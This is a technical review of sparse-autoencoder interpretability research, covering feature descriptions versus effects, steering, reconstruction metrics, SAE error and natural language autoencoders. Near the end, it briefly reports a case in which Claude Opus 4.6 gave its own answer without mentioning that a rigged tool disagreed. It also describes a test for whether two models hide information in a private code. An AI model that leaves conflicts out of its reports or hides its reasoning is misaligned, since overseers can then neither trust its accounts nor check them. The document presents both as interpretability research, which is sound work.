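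The result makes sense even though the direct effect didn't predict it. If an early feature indicates that the current word is "primary", later layers should use it to predict the next word, which is often "school". Someone who knew only the feature's activation description could have guessed this, which is the kind of agreement the 2023 standard requires.

### Responding to a word and promoting it

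Arad and colleagues gave each feature an input score, for what activates it, and an output score, for how it affects the model's output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature most strongly promotes directly. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on one of those tokens. To get the output score, they added the feature while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens became. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

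In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between had low scores on both. Few features anywhere scored high on both, and these often promoted a word that goes with the one they respond to. For example, adding a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

A feature scores high on both measures only if it promotes the same words it responds to, so the scores do not show that readable activations and readable effects rarely go together. A feature that is active on "her" just before "hair", and makes "hair" more likely, would have an input score of zero despite being clear. A feature for Arabic script can score high on both because Arabic usually follows Arabic, but an English word seldom follows itself. The two scores are better evidence of where in the model features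 act on the output than of whether their effects are consistent with their descriptions.

Selecting features by output score helps with steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with the highest output scores, the average number of promoted tokens in texts of up to 20 tokens rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. On AxBench's steering test, they report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that Wu and colleagues had published for SAEs. But their own run without selection already scored higher than those published figures. Compared with that run, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (a factor of 1.2). The higher averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the selection, so they don't measure how well steering would work for an arbitrary concept.

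Choosing features by their activations has a similar weakness when the goal is to change behaviour rather than promote a word. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tests the common method of ranking features by how closely their activations correlate with a behaviour, then steering with the top few. Across several tasks and steering methods, these features were not the best choice.

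### Readable dictionaries and steering

A dictionary whose features are easier to describe might be better for steering on average. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs had about 16,000 features each and covered five designs and six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they computed an automated interpretability score and an AxBench-style steering score based on 100 features.

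They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE steers better in every pair, −1 if it steers worse in every pair, and 0 if the two outcomes are equally common. The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

Part of this agreement may come from sparsity, since an SAE with too many active features could score badly on both interpretability and steering. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with similar L0, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and its interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and −0.22 at an L0 of about 520. Interpretability is therefore at best a weak guide to choosing an SAE for steering, and is useful mainly for sparse SAEs.

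They then selected features by their effect on the output. They measured this effect with Δ Token Confidence, the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens when one feature is amplified. For each SAE, they ranked features by the size of this change, regardless of its direction or which tokens were involved, then tested groups of them and kept the group that steered best.

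| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by Δ Token Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The gain over no selection is large on all three models, though some of it probably comes from using steering results to choose the best group.

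Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.069 after selection, with an interval that includes zero, and conclude that interpretability stops mattering for the features that steer best. The correlation doesn't support this, because it now compares the interpretability of the whole SAE with the percentage by which selection improved its steering, instead of with its steering score. Suppose selection raises the steering score of an interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.30. The more interpretable SAE still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%, so the two SAEs count as evidence against interpretability. To support their conclusion, Wang and colleagues would need to score the selected features for interpretability and compare those scores with how well each feature steers.

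### Describing a feature by its effects

If descriptions based on activations often fail to predict a feature's effects, one remedy is to base them on the effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual method with two alternatives. One gives a language model the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes and suppresses directly. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most. Neither requires searching a large collection of text for passages that activate the feature.

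They tested every description on both activations and effects. For activations, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average than the other five. For effects, the model under study writes three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with other random features amplified. A judge then uses the description to pick the set written with the feature amplified. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

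For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right texts 49% of the time using descriptions written from activations, and 57% using descriptions written from the tokens each feature directly promotes. If the judge recognised the right texts in some cases and guessed in the rest, it recognised them in about 24% of cases using activations and 35% using promoted tokens. So an activation description contains some information about a feature's effects, though not much, and a description written from the effects is only moderately better. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy, so noise probably caused some of the failures.

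On the activation test, descriptions based on activations passed about 57% of the time. For the same features, descriptions that combined the two effect-based methods passed 53% of the time, even though they used no examples of text that activates the feature. Effects and activation conditions must therefore be related for many features. Combining activating examples with promoted tokens raised the pass rate to 67%, though part of that improvement may come from longer descriptions, which give the language model more words to try.

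Downstream effects can even help reveal which inputs activate a supposedly dead feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as never active and built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress. Among features from residual-stream SAEs, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those from MLP SAEs. Nearly three-quarters of the features that activated needed only a start-of-text marker and one token. Such prompts are unlike ordinary text, so the features may still be irrelevant in practice.

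The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that combine into one account | 23% |
| The effect is a more general version of the activation description | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

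By this count, at least 87% of the features have an effect that a person can connect with the activation description. The figure would be lower for a whole dictionary, because the count excludes features whose descriptions failed either test. One feature outside this sample is active on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they point to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

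### One feature removed in many contexts

A written description of a feature's effect assumes that the effect is roughly the same across texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. For every text on which a feature was active, they ran the rest of the model twice, once with the SAE's full reconstruction and once with that reconstruction minus the feature. They measured the effect of removing the feature as the difference between the two sets of logits. Comparing two reconstructions, rather than a reconstruction and the original activation, keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result.

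Doing this for up to 64 texts gives a cloud of effects for each feature. Hoang and colleagues rescale every effect to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and classify the cloud's shape. If the average cosine similarity between pairs of effects is at least 0.8, they classify the feature as having one consistent direction. Otherwise, they check whether the effects lie along one line with opposite signs, form several tight groups, or fit into a space of a few dimensions. They don't classify features with fewer than eight usable effects.

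The researchers expected the answer to depend on what a feature is for, and they compared two kinds. Value-like features relate to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. For these, they used features selected with the RAVEL test for changing a city's country. Pointer-like features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. The researchers looked for these in four tasks: copying from a random string, giving the label that the prompt assigned to certain words, completing rules about invented creatures, and translating single words. They chose features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, across many different prompts.

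| Features | Number classified | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | No clear structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) | 6,620 (86%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) | 718 (62%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) | 1,211 (69%) |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 (1%) | 233 (97%) |

The effects of the remaining 26 value-like features either lay along one line with opposite signs or fell into separate groups. Only 25 of 10,632 value-like features, or 0.2%, had one consistent direction. Three pointer-like features did, a larger share at 1.3%, but three cases are too few to conclude much from. Value-like features were clearly more likely than pointer-like features to have effects within a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France could make rival countries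 more likely in one sentence and change predictions about language in another.

The model's accuracy depends heavily on the pointer-like features, even though their effects are irregular. Removing nine of them together from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active control features left it at 94% on average. Accuracy also dropped sharply on the other tasks, although removing some sets of pointer-like features from the ReLU SAE made little difference. On copying, for example, accuracy fell only to 96%, compared with 98% for the control.

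A feature's effects can be easy to interpret even if they don't share a direction. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word. Removing it lowers the logit of "apple" by 2 when the word is "apple", and the logit of "car" by 2 when the word is "car". These two effects have a cosine similarity of 0, but "lowers the logit of the word being copied" describes both exactly. The feature would still be useless as a fixed direction for making the model write about apples.

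The very low rate among value-like features also needs caution. For the ReLU SAE, the selection included 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and surely not all of them represent countries. The comparison also covers logits for the entire vocabulary, including the implausible next tokens that obscured real agreement in Bricken and colleagues' study. Repeating the analysis with only plausible next tokens might show more consistent effects. The numbers come from one layer of one model, and Hoang and colleagues describe their thresholds as choices for reporting rather than universal constants.

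### Two explanations for a mismatch

When a feature has a clear activation description but confusing effects, the SAE may have divided the activation in the wrong place. SAE training doesn't take later layers into account, so a feature may cover only part of what those layers use as a unit, or combine several units. The features for "the" and for possessives such as "whose" may be an example, since they have different triggers but nearly identical effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering* also found that features whose directions resemble a linear probe's direction steer about equally well, and attributes this to the SAE splitting one useful direction among several features. If dividing activations in the wrong place is the usual cause of mismatches, better dictionaries should have fewer of them.

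The other explanation is that detecting a condition and causing an output are different roles, and a correct feature may have only one of them. Most layers of a deep model prepare information for later layers, so we shouldn't expect every feature to favour particular output tokens. On this view, a feature that reliably detects business rivalry is useful for monitoring regardless of its effect on the next word. Similarly, a feature that reliably makes the model write about hair is useful for steering even if its activations are hard to describe. The 2023 standard would then be too strict for some purposes, though still appropriate for explaining how an input leads to an output.

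The shift from input to output scores across layers fits the idea of separate roles, and so do the pointer-like features. But we can use that idea to explain away any mismatch after the fact, so it needs a test that it could fail. Variation in the logits isn't enough of a test by itself, because a correct copying feature and an arbitrary mixture of features would both change the logits in many directions.

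A suitable experiment would try to repair features that have accurate activation descriptions but inconsistent effects. Researchers would divide the texts on which each feature is active into two sets. On the first set, they would try merging the feature with similar ones and splitting it into parts, looking for versions with more consistent effects on later layers. They would also write a rule that predicts the original feature's effect from the context, such as "removal lowers the logit of the word being copied". They would test the new versions and the rule on the second set, which should include words that never appeared in the first.

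If a repaired feature has more predictable effects on the new texts and is just as easy to describe, the original was badly divided. If no repair helps but the rule predicts the effects well, the feature was sound and its effect depends on context. For example, a true copying feature should lower the logit of "pear" the first time "pear" is the word to copy, while a mixture of an apple feature and a car feature should not. If neither the repairs nor the rule predicts the effects, the feature fails the 2023 condition, though it may still work as a monitor.

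The experiment needs two controls. Splitting a feature into more parts gives more freedom to fit the data, so the repaired versions should also beat random splits into the same number of parts. The researchers should then run the procedure on a small hand-built network whose correct features they know, including some that copy. If the procedure "repairs" those features too, it can't distinguish a bad division from a context-dependent effect.

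## How much of the layer the features explain, and how much is enough

The 2023 standard also requires the features to explain a significant portion of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary explained 79% and their largest 94.5%, but warned that both figures were probably too high. The size of any overestimate depends on what the features are compared with and on whether one counts features that nobody can describe well.

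### Loss recovered and its baseline

Loss recovered places the damage from a reconstruction on a scale between the intact model and the model without the layer:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. Setting one layer's output to zero raises the loss to 4.0, and replacing that output with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3.21. Loss recovered is $(4.0-3.21)/(4.0-3.0)=0.79$, or 79%.

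Some of the damage may come from the zero itself, which may be a value that later layers never normally receive. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the output to its average over many texts. If mean ablation raises the loss to only 3.5, the same features recover $(3.5-3.21)/(3.5-3.0)=0.58$, or 58%. The loss with the reconstruction is still 3.21, so the score changes only because the baseline did.

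The baseline matters most for SAEs trained on the residual stream. An MLP layer adds only one term to the stream, and a deep model can often work without it. Zeroing the stream itself removes everything the earlier layers computed, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues calculated that their GPT-4 SAE with 16 million features recovers 98.2% of the loss on this scale, but they report the number only for completeness.

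Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the intact model gives 40% to the correct token and 40% to a sensible alternative. If using the reconstruction shifts the second 40% to nonsense, the loss stays the same. Gao and colleagues therefore also measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

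### Measuring the damage in training

Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. With their largest SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The figures of 98.2% and 10% describe the same SAE. Both can be true because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when the residual stream is set to zero. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. If training with ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would also have a loss of about 2.18.

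Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, compare the loss after a replacement with the original model's loss earlier in training. When they replaced one MLP layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder, a sparse substitute for the layer, the loss rose to the original model's level after 25% of its training data. Inserting one SAE into the residual stream raised the loss to about the original model's level after 10%.

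Paulo and Belrose could only estimate these percentages roughly, because Pythia-160M's loss on the test prompts doesn't fall steadily during training. The percentages also depend on how fast the model was still improving. If the last three-quarters of the training data hardly lowered the loss, even a small rise would return it to its level at the 25% mark.

Still, the scale is useful because it suggests what may be missing. A model trained with a tenth of the compute may lack many of the abilities that make the full model interesting, and the features may fail to account for those same abilities. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error at a fixed L0. All of these figures are for a replacement at a single layer, while explaining a whole model would require one at every layer.

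### When one direction dominates the variance

Measuring explained variance doesn't require removing the layer, but the result can be even more misleading. Some models produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Earlier work links them to attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention whatever the text is about. Massive activations can make most of the variance lie along one direction, the first principal component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that this component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models.

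If $w$ is the main component's share of the variance and $U$ stands for the unexplained fraction, then

$$U_{\text{total}}=w\,U_{\text{main}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

An SAE reconstructs the main component almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{main}}$ is close to zero and

$$U_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the main component unexplained. Because only about 0.11% of the total variance lies outside that component, this error amounts to only 0.04% of the total variance ($0.33\times 0.0011\approx 0.0004$). The usual score therefore understates the error outside the main component by a factor of about 890. For GPT-2, where the main component holds 97% of the variance, a score of 99.6% corresponds to an error of about 14% outside that component.

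The main component also distorts rankings of which features matter most. Suppose it points along the first axis and the activation is $(6,0)$. One feature with direction $(1,0)$ can reconstruct this at strength 6. Two features with directions $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,-0.8)$ can also reconstruct it, each at strength 5, because their second coordinates cancel. Ablating the first of these leaves $(3,-4)$, so later layers receive $-4$ on the second axis, where the original activation had 0. The ablated feature then looks important, although much of the damage comes from breaking the cancellation.

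Delisle and Tan found many features of this kind. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in an SAE trained from another starting point. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the main component caused 88 to 100% of the average damage. TopK does not favor the single aligned feature over the pair, because both solutions are exact. A penalty on total strength does, because the single feature's strength is 6 and the pair's is 10. Adding such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed L0 and reconstruction error by less than 1%.

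Their main correction is to subtract the main component before training, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back before the activation goes to the next layer. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred across runs. The error outside the main component fell by a third for Qwen, from 33% to about 22%, but by less than 5% for the other models. The correction therefore helps more with making the important features reproducible than with reducing reconstruction error. For an existing SAE, researchers can report the error outside the main component and exclude features that partly point along it from the ranking.

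How much this affects a published score depends on preprocessing. For Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the main component is typically 2.1 times the total unexplained share, and for Qwen Scope it is about 99 times. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the two shares differ by 5% or less. OpenAI centres and rescales every activation before encoding it. When Delisle and Tan measured one of the same GPT-2 dictionaries without this rescaling, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9. Qwen Scope's developers excluded extreme activations from training, and leaving out about 0.8% of activations lowered its ratio to about 1.03. Readers need to know these details to compare two explained variances.

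Even an accurate measure of reconstruction doesn't show that different training runs learn the same features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the directions learned in different runs are hardly more alike than random ones.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The unexplained part may matter little if it is only noise, but Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that an SAE's errors increased the model's loss more than random errors of the same size did. He called such errors pathological. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two follow-up studies with a better baseline. These studies moved activations along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction, and the gap disappeared.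 SAE errors therefore don't seem uniquely harmful. But the better baseline mixes in information from an unrelated text, so matching it is little evidence that the errors are harmless.

Engels and colleagues studied the errors SAEs leave, which they call "dark matter". They fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation, and tested it on held-out activations. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, often around half. They had not expected the errors to be so predictable. One plausible reason is that the SAE's dictionary lacks some features. A missing feature's whole contribution ends up in the error, and a linear map can predict that contribution from the activation.

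In the middle layers Engels and colleagues examined, larger dictionaries at the same L0 had less of this linear error, as expected if they were learning the missing features. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes. They then trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and descriptions of its features were about five percentage points less accurate. These modest gaps fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. The nonlinear error still affects the model, since adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction lowered the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

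They also tried to shrink the nonlinear error by choosing better strengths for the existing directions. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so poor detectors are probably not the main cause. SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

Gao and colleagues had already seen signs of a limit. Their scaling formula fitted much better when it included an error that doesn't vanish as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4, with $k$ active features per token, this term is

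$$\exp(-1.32-0.085\ln k)$$

Even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained with 32 active features, and 18% with 128. Gao and colleagues extrapolated these figures far beyond the dictionaries they trained, and they only speculate about the cause, which could be noise or some structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

More recent work suggests that training SAEs on a single subject can reduce the linear part of their error. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, and their errors were smaller and less linear. This supports the idea that general SAEs leave out features for lack of room, but the evidence covers only medical text.

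A dictionary can lack features for ordinary knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from the study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list all the London boroughs when asked, but a dictionary with 34 million features contained features for only about 60% of them.

Errors are a particular problem for researchers who trace one prediction through features in many layers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers working on circuit tracing drew graphs of how features influence one another and the output, with the unexplained part of each layer shown as separate error nodes. They gave each graph two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error node. The completeness score measures the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, then averages these shares, giving more weight to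 nodes with more influence on the output.

Suppose features supply 90% of the input to a prediction, tokens supply 70% of the input to those features, and errors supply the rest in both cases. The replacement score is $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. The completeness score is higher because it averages over the nodes instead of multiplying the shares along each path. A long explanation can therefore have a low replacement score even if errors contribute little at each step. Both scores are computed for one prompt at a time, so they are more relevant to a particular explanation than an average over a large dataset. Neither score depends on whether anyone can describe the features.

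### Training on the model's output

SAE training prioritizes whatever is large in the activation, which may not be what the model uses most. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) address this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by changing the training objective. In end-to-end training, they insert the SAE's output into the frozen language model and train the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same, as measured by KL divergence, while using few features.

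On GPT-2, at the same L0, end-to-end SAEs increased the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary ones. The table compares three SAEs from the same layer that did similar damage:

| Training | L0 | Working features | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Giving the ordinary SAEs more features or more data didn't close the gap with end-to-end SAEs. This is good evidence that ordinary SAEs use much of their capacity on details that hardly affect the output. End-to-end SAEs reconstruct the activations worse, so judging a dictionary by explained variance can undervalue it.

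But a model can reach the same prediction by a different route. With plain end-to-end training, activations in all later layers differed much more from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. The features might work through part of a later layer that the model doesn't normally use for that purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing later layers' activations, which gives the third row of the table. Those activations then matched the originals about as well as with an ordinary SAE. The features were at least as interpretable, although training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

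Interpretable effects are also weaker evidence for an SAE trained end to end than for an ordinary one, because the training objective includes the model's output and so training partly optimises for good effects and a low loss. Braun and colleagues accept that they are optimising the measure itself, but argue that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible. That is reasonable if other evidence, such as how the features behave on new kinds of text, then confirms them.

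### What the descriptions explain

All of these scores use the features' exact strengths, which the encoder computes from the activation. Someone who has only the descriptions doesn't know those strengths. The gap can be large even on a simple task. In Munigety's study of GPT-2, the fifteen name features explained 31% of the variance, while the full SAE explained 99.7%.

Paulo and Belrose tested descriptions directly, using a version of the combined measure that Bricken and colleagues had proposed in 2023. They began with the transcoder for Pythia-160M, which has 32,768 features and keeps 32 active on each token. A language model had written a one-sentence description of each feature. They then replaced the transcoder's encoder with a Llama model that had to predict the features' strengths from these descriptions:

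1. For each feature, Llama reads the description and a passage, and rates from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.
2. The researchers take the average rating, weighted by the probability that Llama gives to each number.
3. They rescale the predictions for each feature so that low, medium and high values occur about as often as they do in the feature's real activations.
4. They keep the 32 largest predictions, add up the corresponding directions, and run the rest of Pythia as usual.

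Testing this on 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions. With every feature's strength predicted this way, Pythia's loss matched that of a version trained on only 10 to 15% of its data. This was statistically similar to setting the layer's output to zero. Predicting that every feature was inactive, without using the descriptions, would have done only slightly worse. Using predicted strengths for a random subset of features did more damage than setting those features to zero, although starting with the features that had the best descriptions worked better. Without the rescaling step, the loss was as high as that of a barely trained Pythia.

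The main problem is the number of features. If Llama correctly identified 99% of inactive features (a specificity, or true-negative rate, of 99%), it would still wrongly activate more than 320 of the 32,768 features on each token, compared with 32 that are truly active. The measured specificity was about 80%, which implies roughly 6,500 false activations. To keep false activations down to 32, Llama would need a specificity of about 99.9%, and it would still have to find all the true ones. Searching ordinary text for a rare feature is difficult for the same reason, but here the errors accumulate across features on a single token.

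Rescaling sets most of the false activations back to zero, but it also removes many true ones. The result depends heavily on how well the researchers estimate the distribution of Llama's predictions, and they had only 10,000 passages to estimate it from. When they rescaled to the empirical distribution of activations instead, the rewritten model did better than zeroing. They expect the ordinary procedure would have come close to that result with 100,000 passages, but they didn't have the resources to try. The descriptions therefore contain some usable information, even if the comparison with zeroing suggests otherwise.

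The test also leaves little room for good descriptions to improve the result. Even with the true strengths, the transcoder reduces Pythia to the level of training on 25% of its data, and removing the layer entirely reduces it to 10 to 15%. A stronger judge and more detailed descriptions might do better. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence on how much of a layer people can account for in words, and it shows that they can account for very little of this one.

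### Reconstructing activations from text

Another approach replaces the fixed dictionary with a new description for every activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first copy reads an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from this text alone. Both first learn from summaries of the text that produced the activation, after which the reconstruction usually explains 30 to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first copy for accurate reconstructions, which raises explained variance to between 60% and 80% for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

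These figures aren't directly comparable with an SAE's explained variance or with the result for Pythia. The second model is a large network that can fill in much of what an activation probably contains, and nobody has described how it does so. Reconstruction could also be good because the descriptions carry information in a private code shared by the two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Explained variance fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

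However, that meaning is often wrong. The descriptions contain a substantial number of false claims about the input, and the rate stays about the same as training improves the reconstruction. For instance, one description contained the false claim that a passage on Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference wasn't consistent enough to check individual claims. So a description can support an accurate reconstruction and still mislead a reader who takes each sentence at face value.

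Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They tested this hypothesis with a graph of SAE features, which supported it. A feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

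### Explaining the output without the computation

Even a perfect reconstruction of a layer's activations would not fully explain the layer. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on the outputs of the neurons in an MLP layer. Its features can show what those activations contain and how each part affects the model's output, but not how the neurons computed those parts from the layer's input.

The rest of the network receives only the layer's output, so features that account for that output account for everything the layer contributes. Individual neurons therefore don't need explaining if the goal is to explain what the layer adds to a prediction. Explaining how the layer recognises Arabic script, or predicting whether it would still do so on unfamiliar text, takes more than accounting for its output.

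Transcoders are a stronger reply because they cover the step from input to output. Each feature has a detector $w_i$ that reads the layer's input, and a direction $d_i$ that it adds to the output. If an earlier feature $j$ contributes $f_j d_j$ to the input, its contribution to the detector's result is

$$f_j\,(w_i\cdot d_j)$$

before any threshold or selection step. The part in brackets comes from the weights alone and is the same for every text. A researcher can therefore see which earlier features tend to activate a later one, which would be much harder to work out from the original neurons.

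A transcoder describes a replacement for the layer, which may work differently from the layer itself. Suppose a layer adds two digits by some general method. A transcoder with 100 features could give each pair of digits its own feature that outputs the right sum. It would match the layer on every pair with only one feature active at a time, but it would be a lookup table, and nobody could learn the layer's method from it. Low error on ordinary text can't rule this out. Paulo and Belrose's transcoder also includes a direct linear path from input to output, which improves accuracy without using any features. The features don't explain the part of the layer's function that this path captures.

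A fairer test of whether the transcoder works the same way as the layer would change the layer's input in ways the transcoder didn't encounter in training, then compare their outputs. If the outputs still matched, that would be better evidence of a shared method than a lower average loss on text similar to the training data.

### How much is enough

The required coverage depends on the claim, so no single percentage can serve as a threshold. To check whether the features account for a particular prediction, a researcher can replace the original activation with the reconstruction and see whether the model still gives the same answer with similar confidence. If the answer changes, the features miss part of what produced the original answer, even if the dictionary recovers 99% of the loss on average.

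Average scores are almost useless for showing that something is absent. Suppose a dangerous topic accounts for one token in 100,000, and the dictionary misses it, raising the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.00005. On the scale in the first example, where removing the layer raises the loss by 1.0, loss recovered falls by 0.005 percentage points. No one would notice this in a score of 79%, or even of 99.9%. A larger SAE may not fix the problem, since Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct poorly the same tokens that smaller ones do. A researcher who needs to rule out a topic has to measure the error on text about that topic.

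Researchers should also test claims about human understanding as Paulo and Belrose did, by predicting feature strengths from descriptions. This test is much easier to pass when the claim is narrow. If an explanation of one behaviour involves 100 features, a specificity of 99% produces about one false activation per token, compared with more than 320 for the whole layer. Descriptions that are far too vague to rewrite a whole layer could therefore still be good enough to explain one behaviour, and researchers can check this with a small fraction of the computation.
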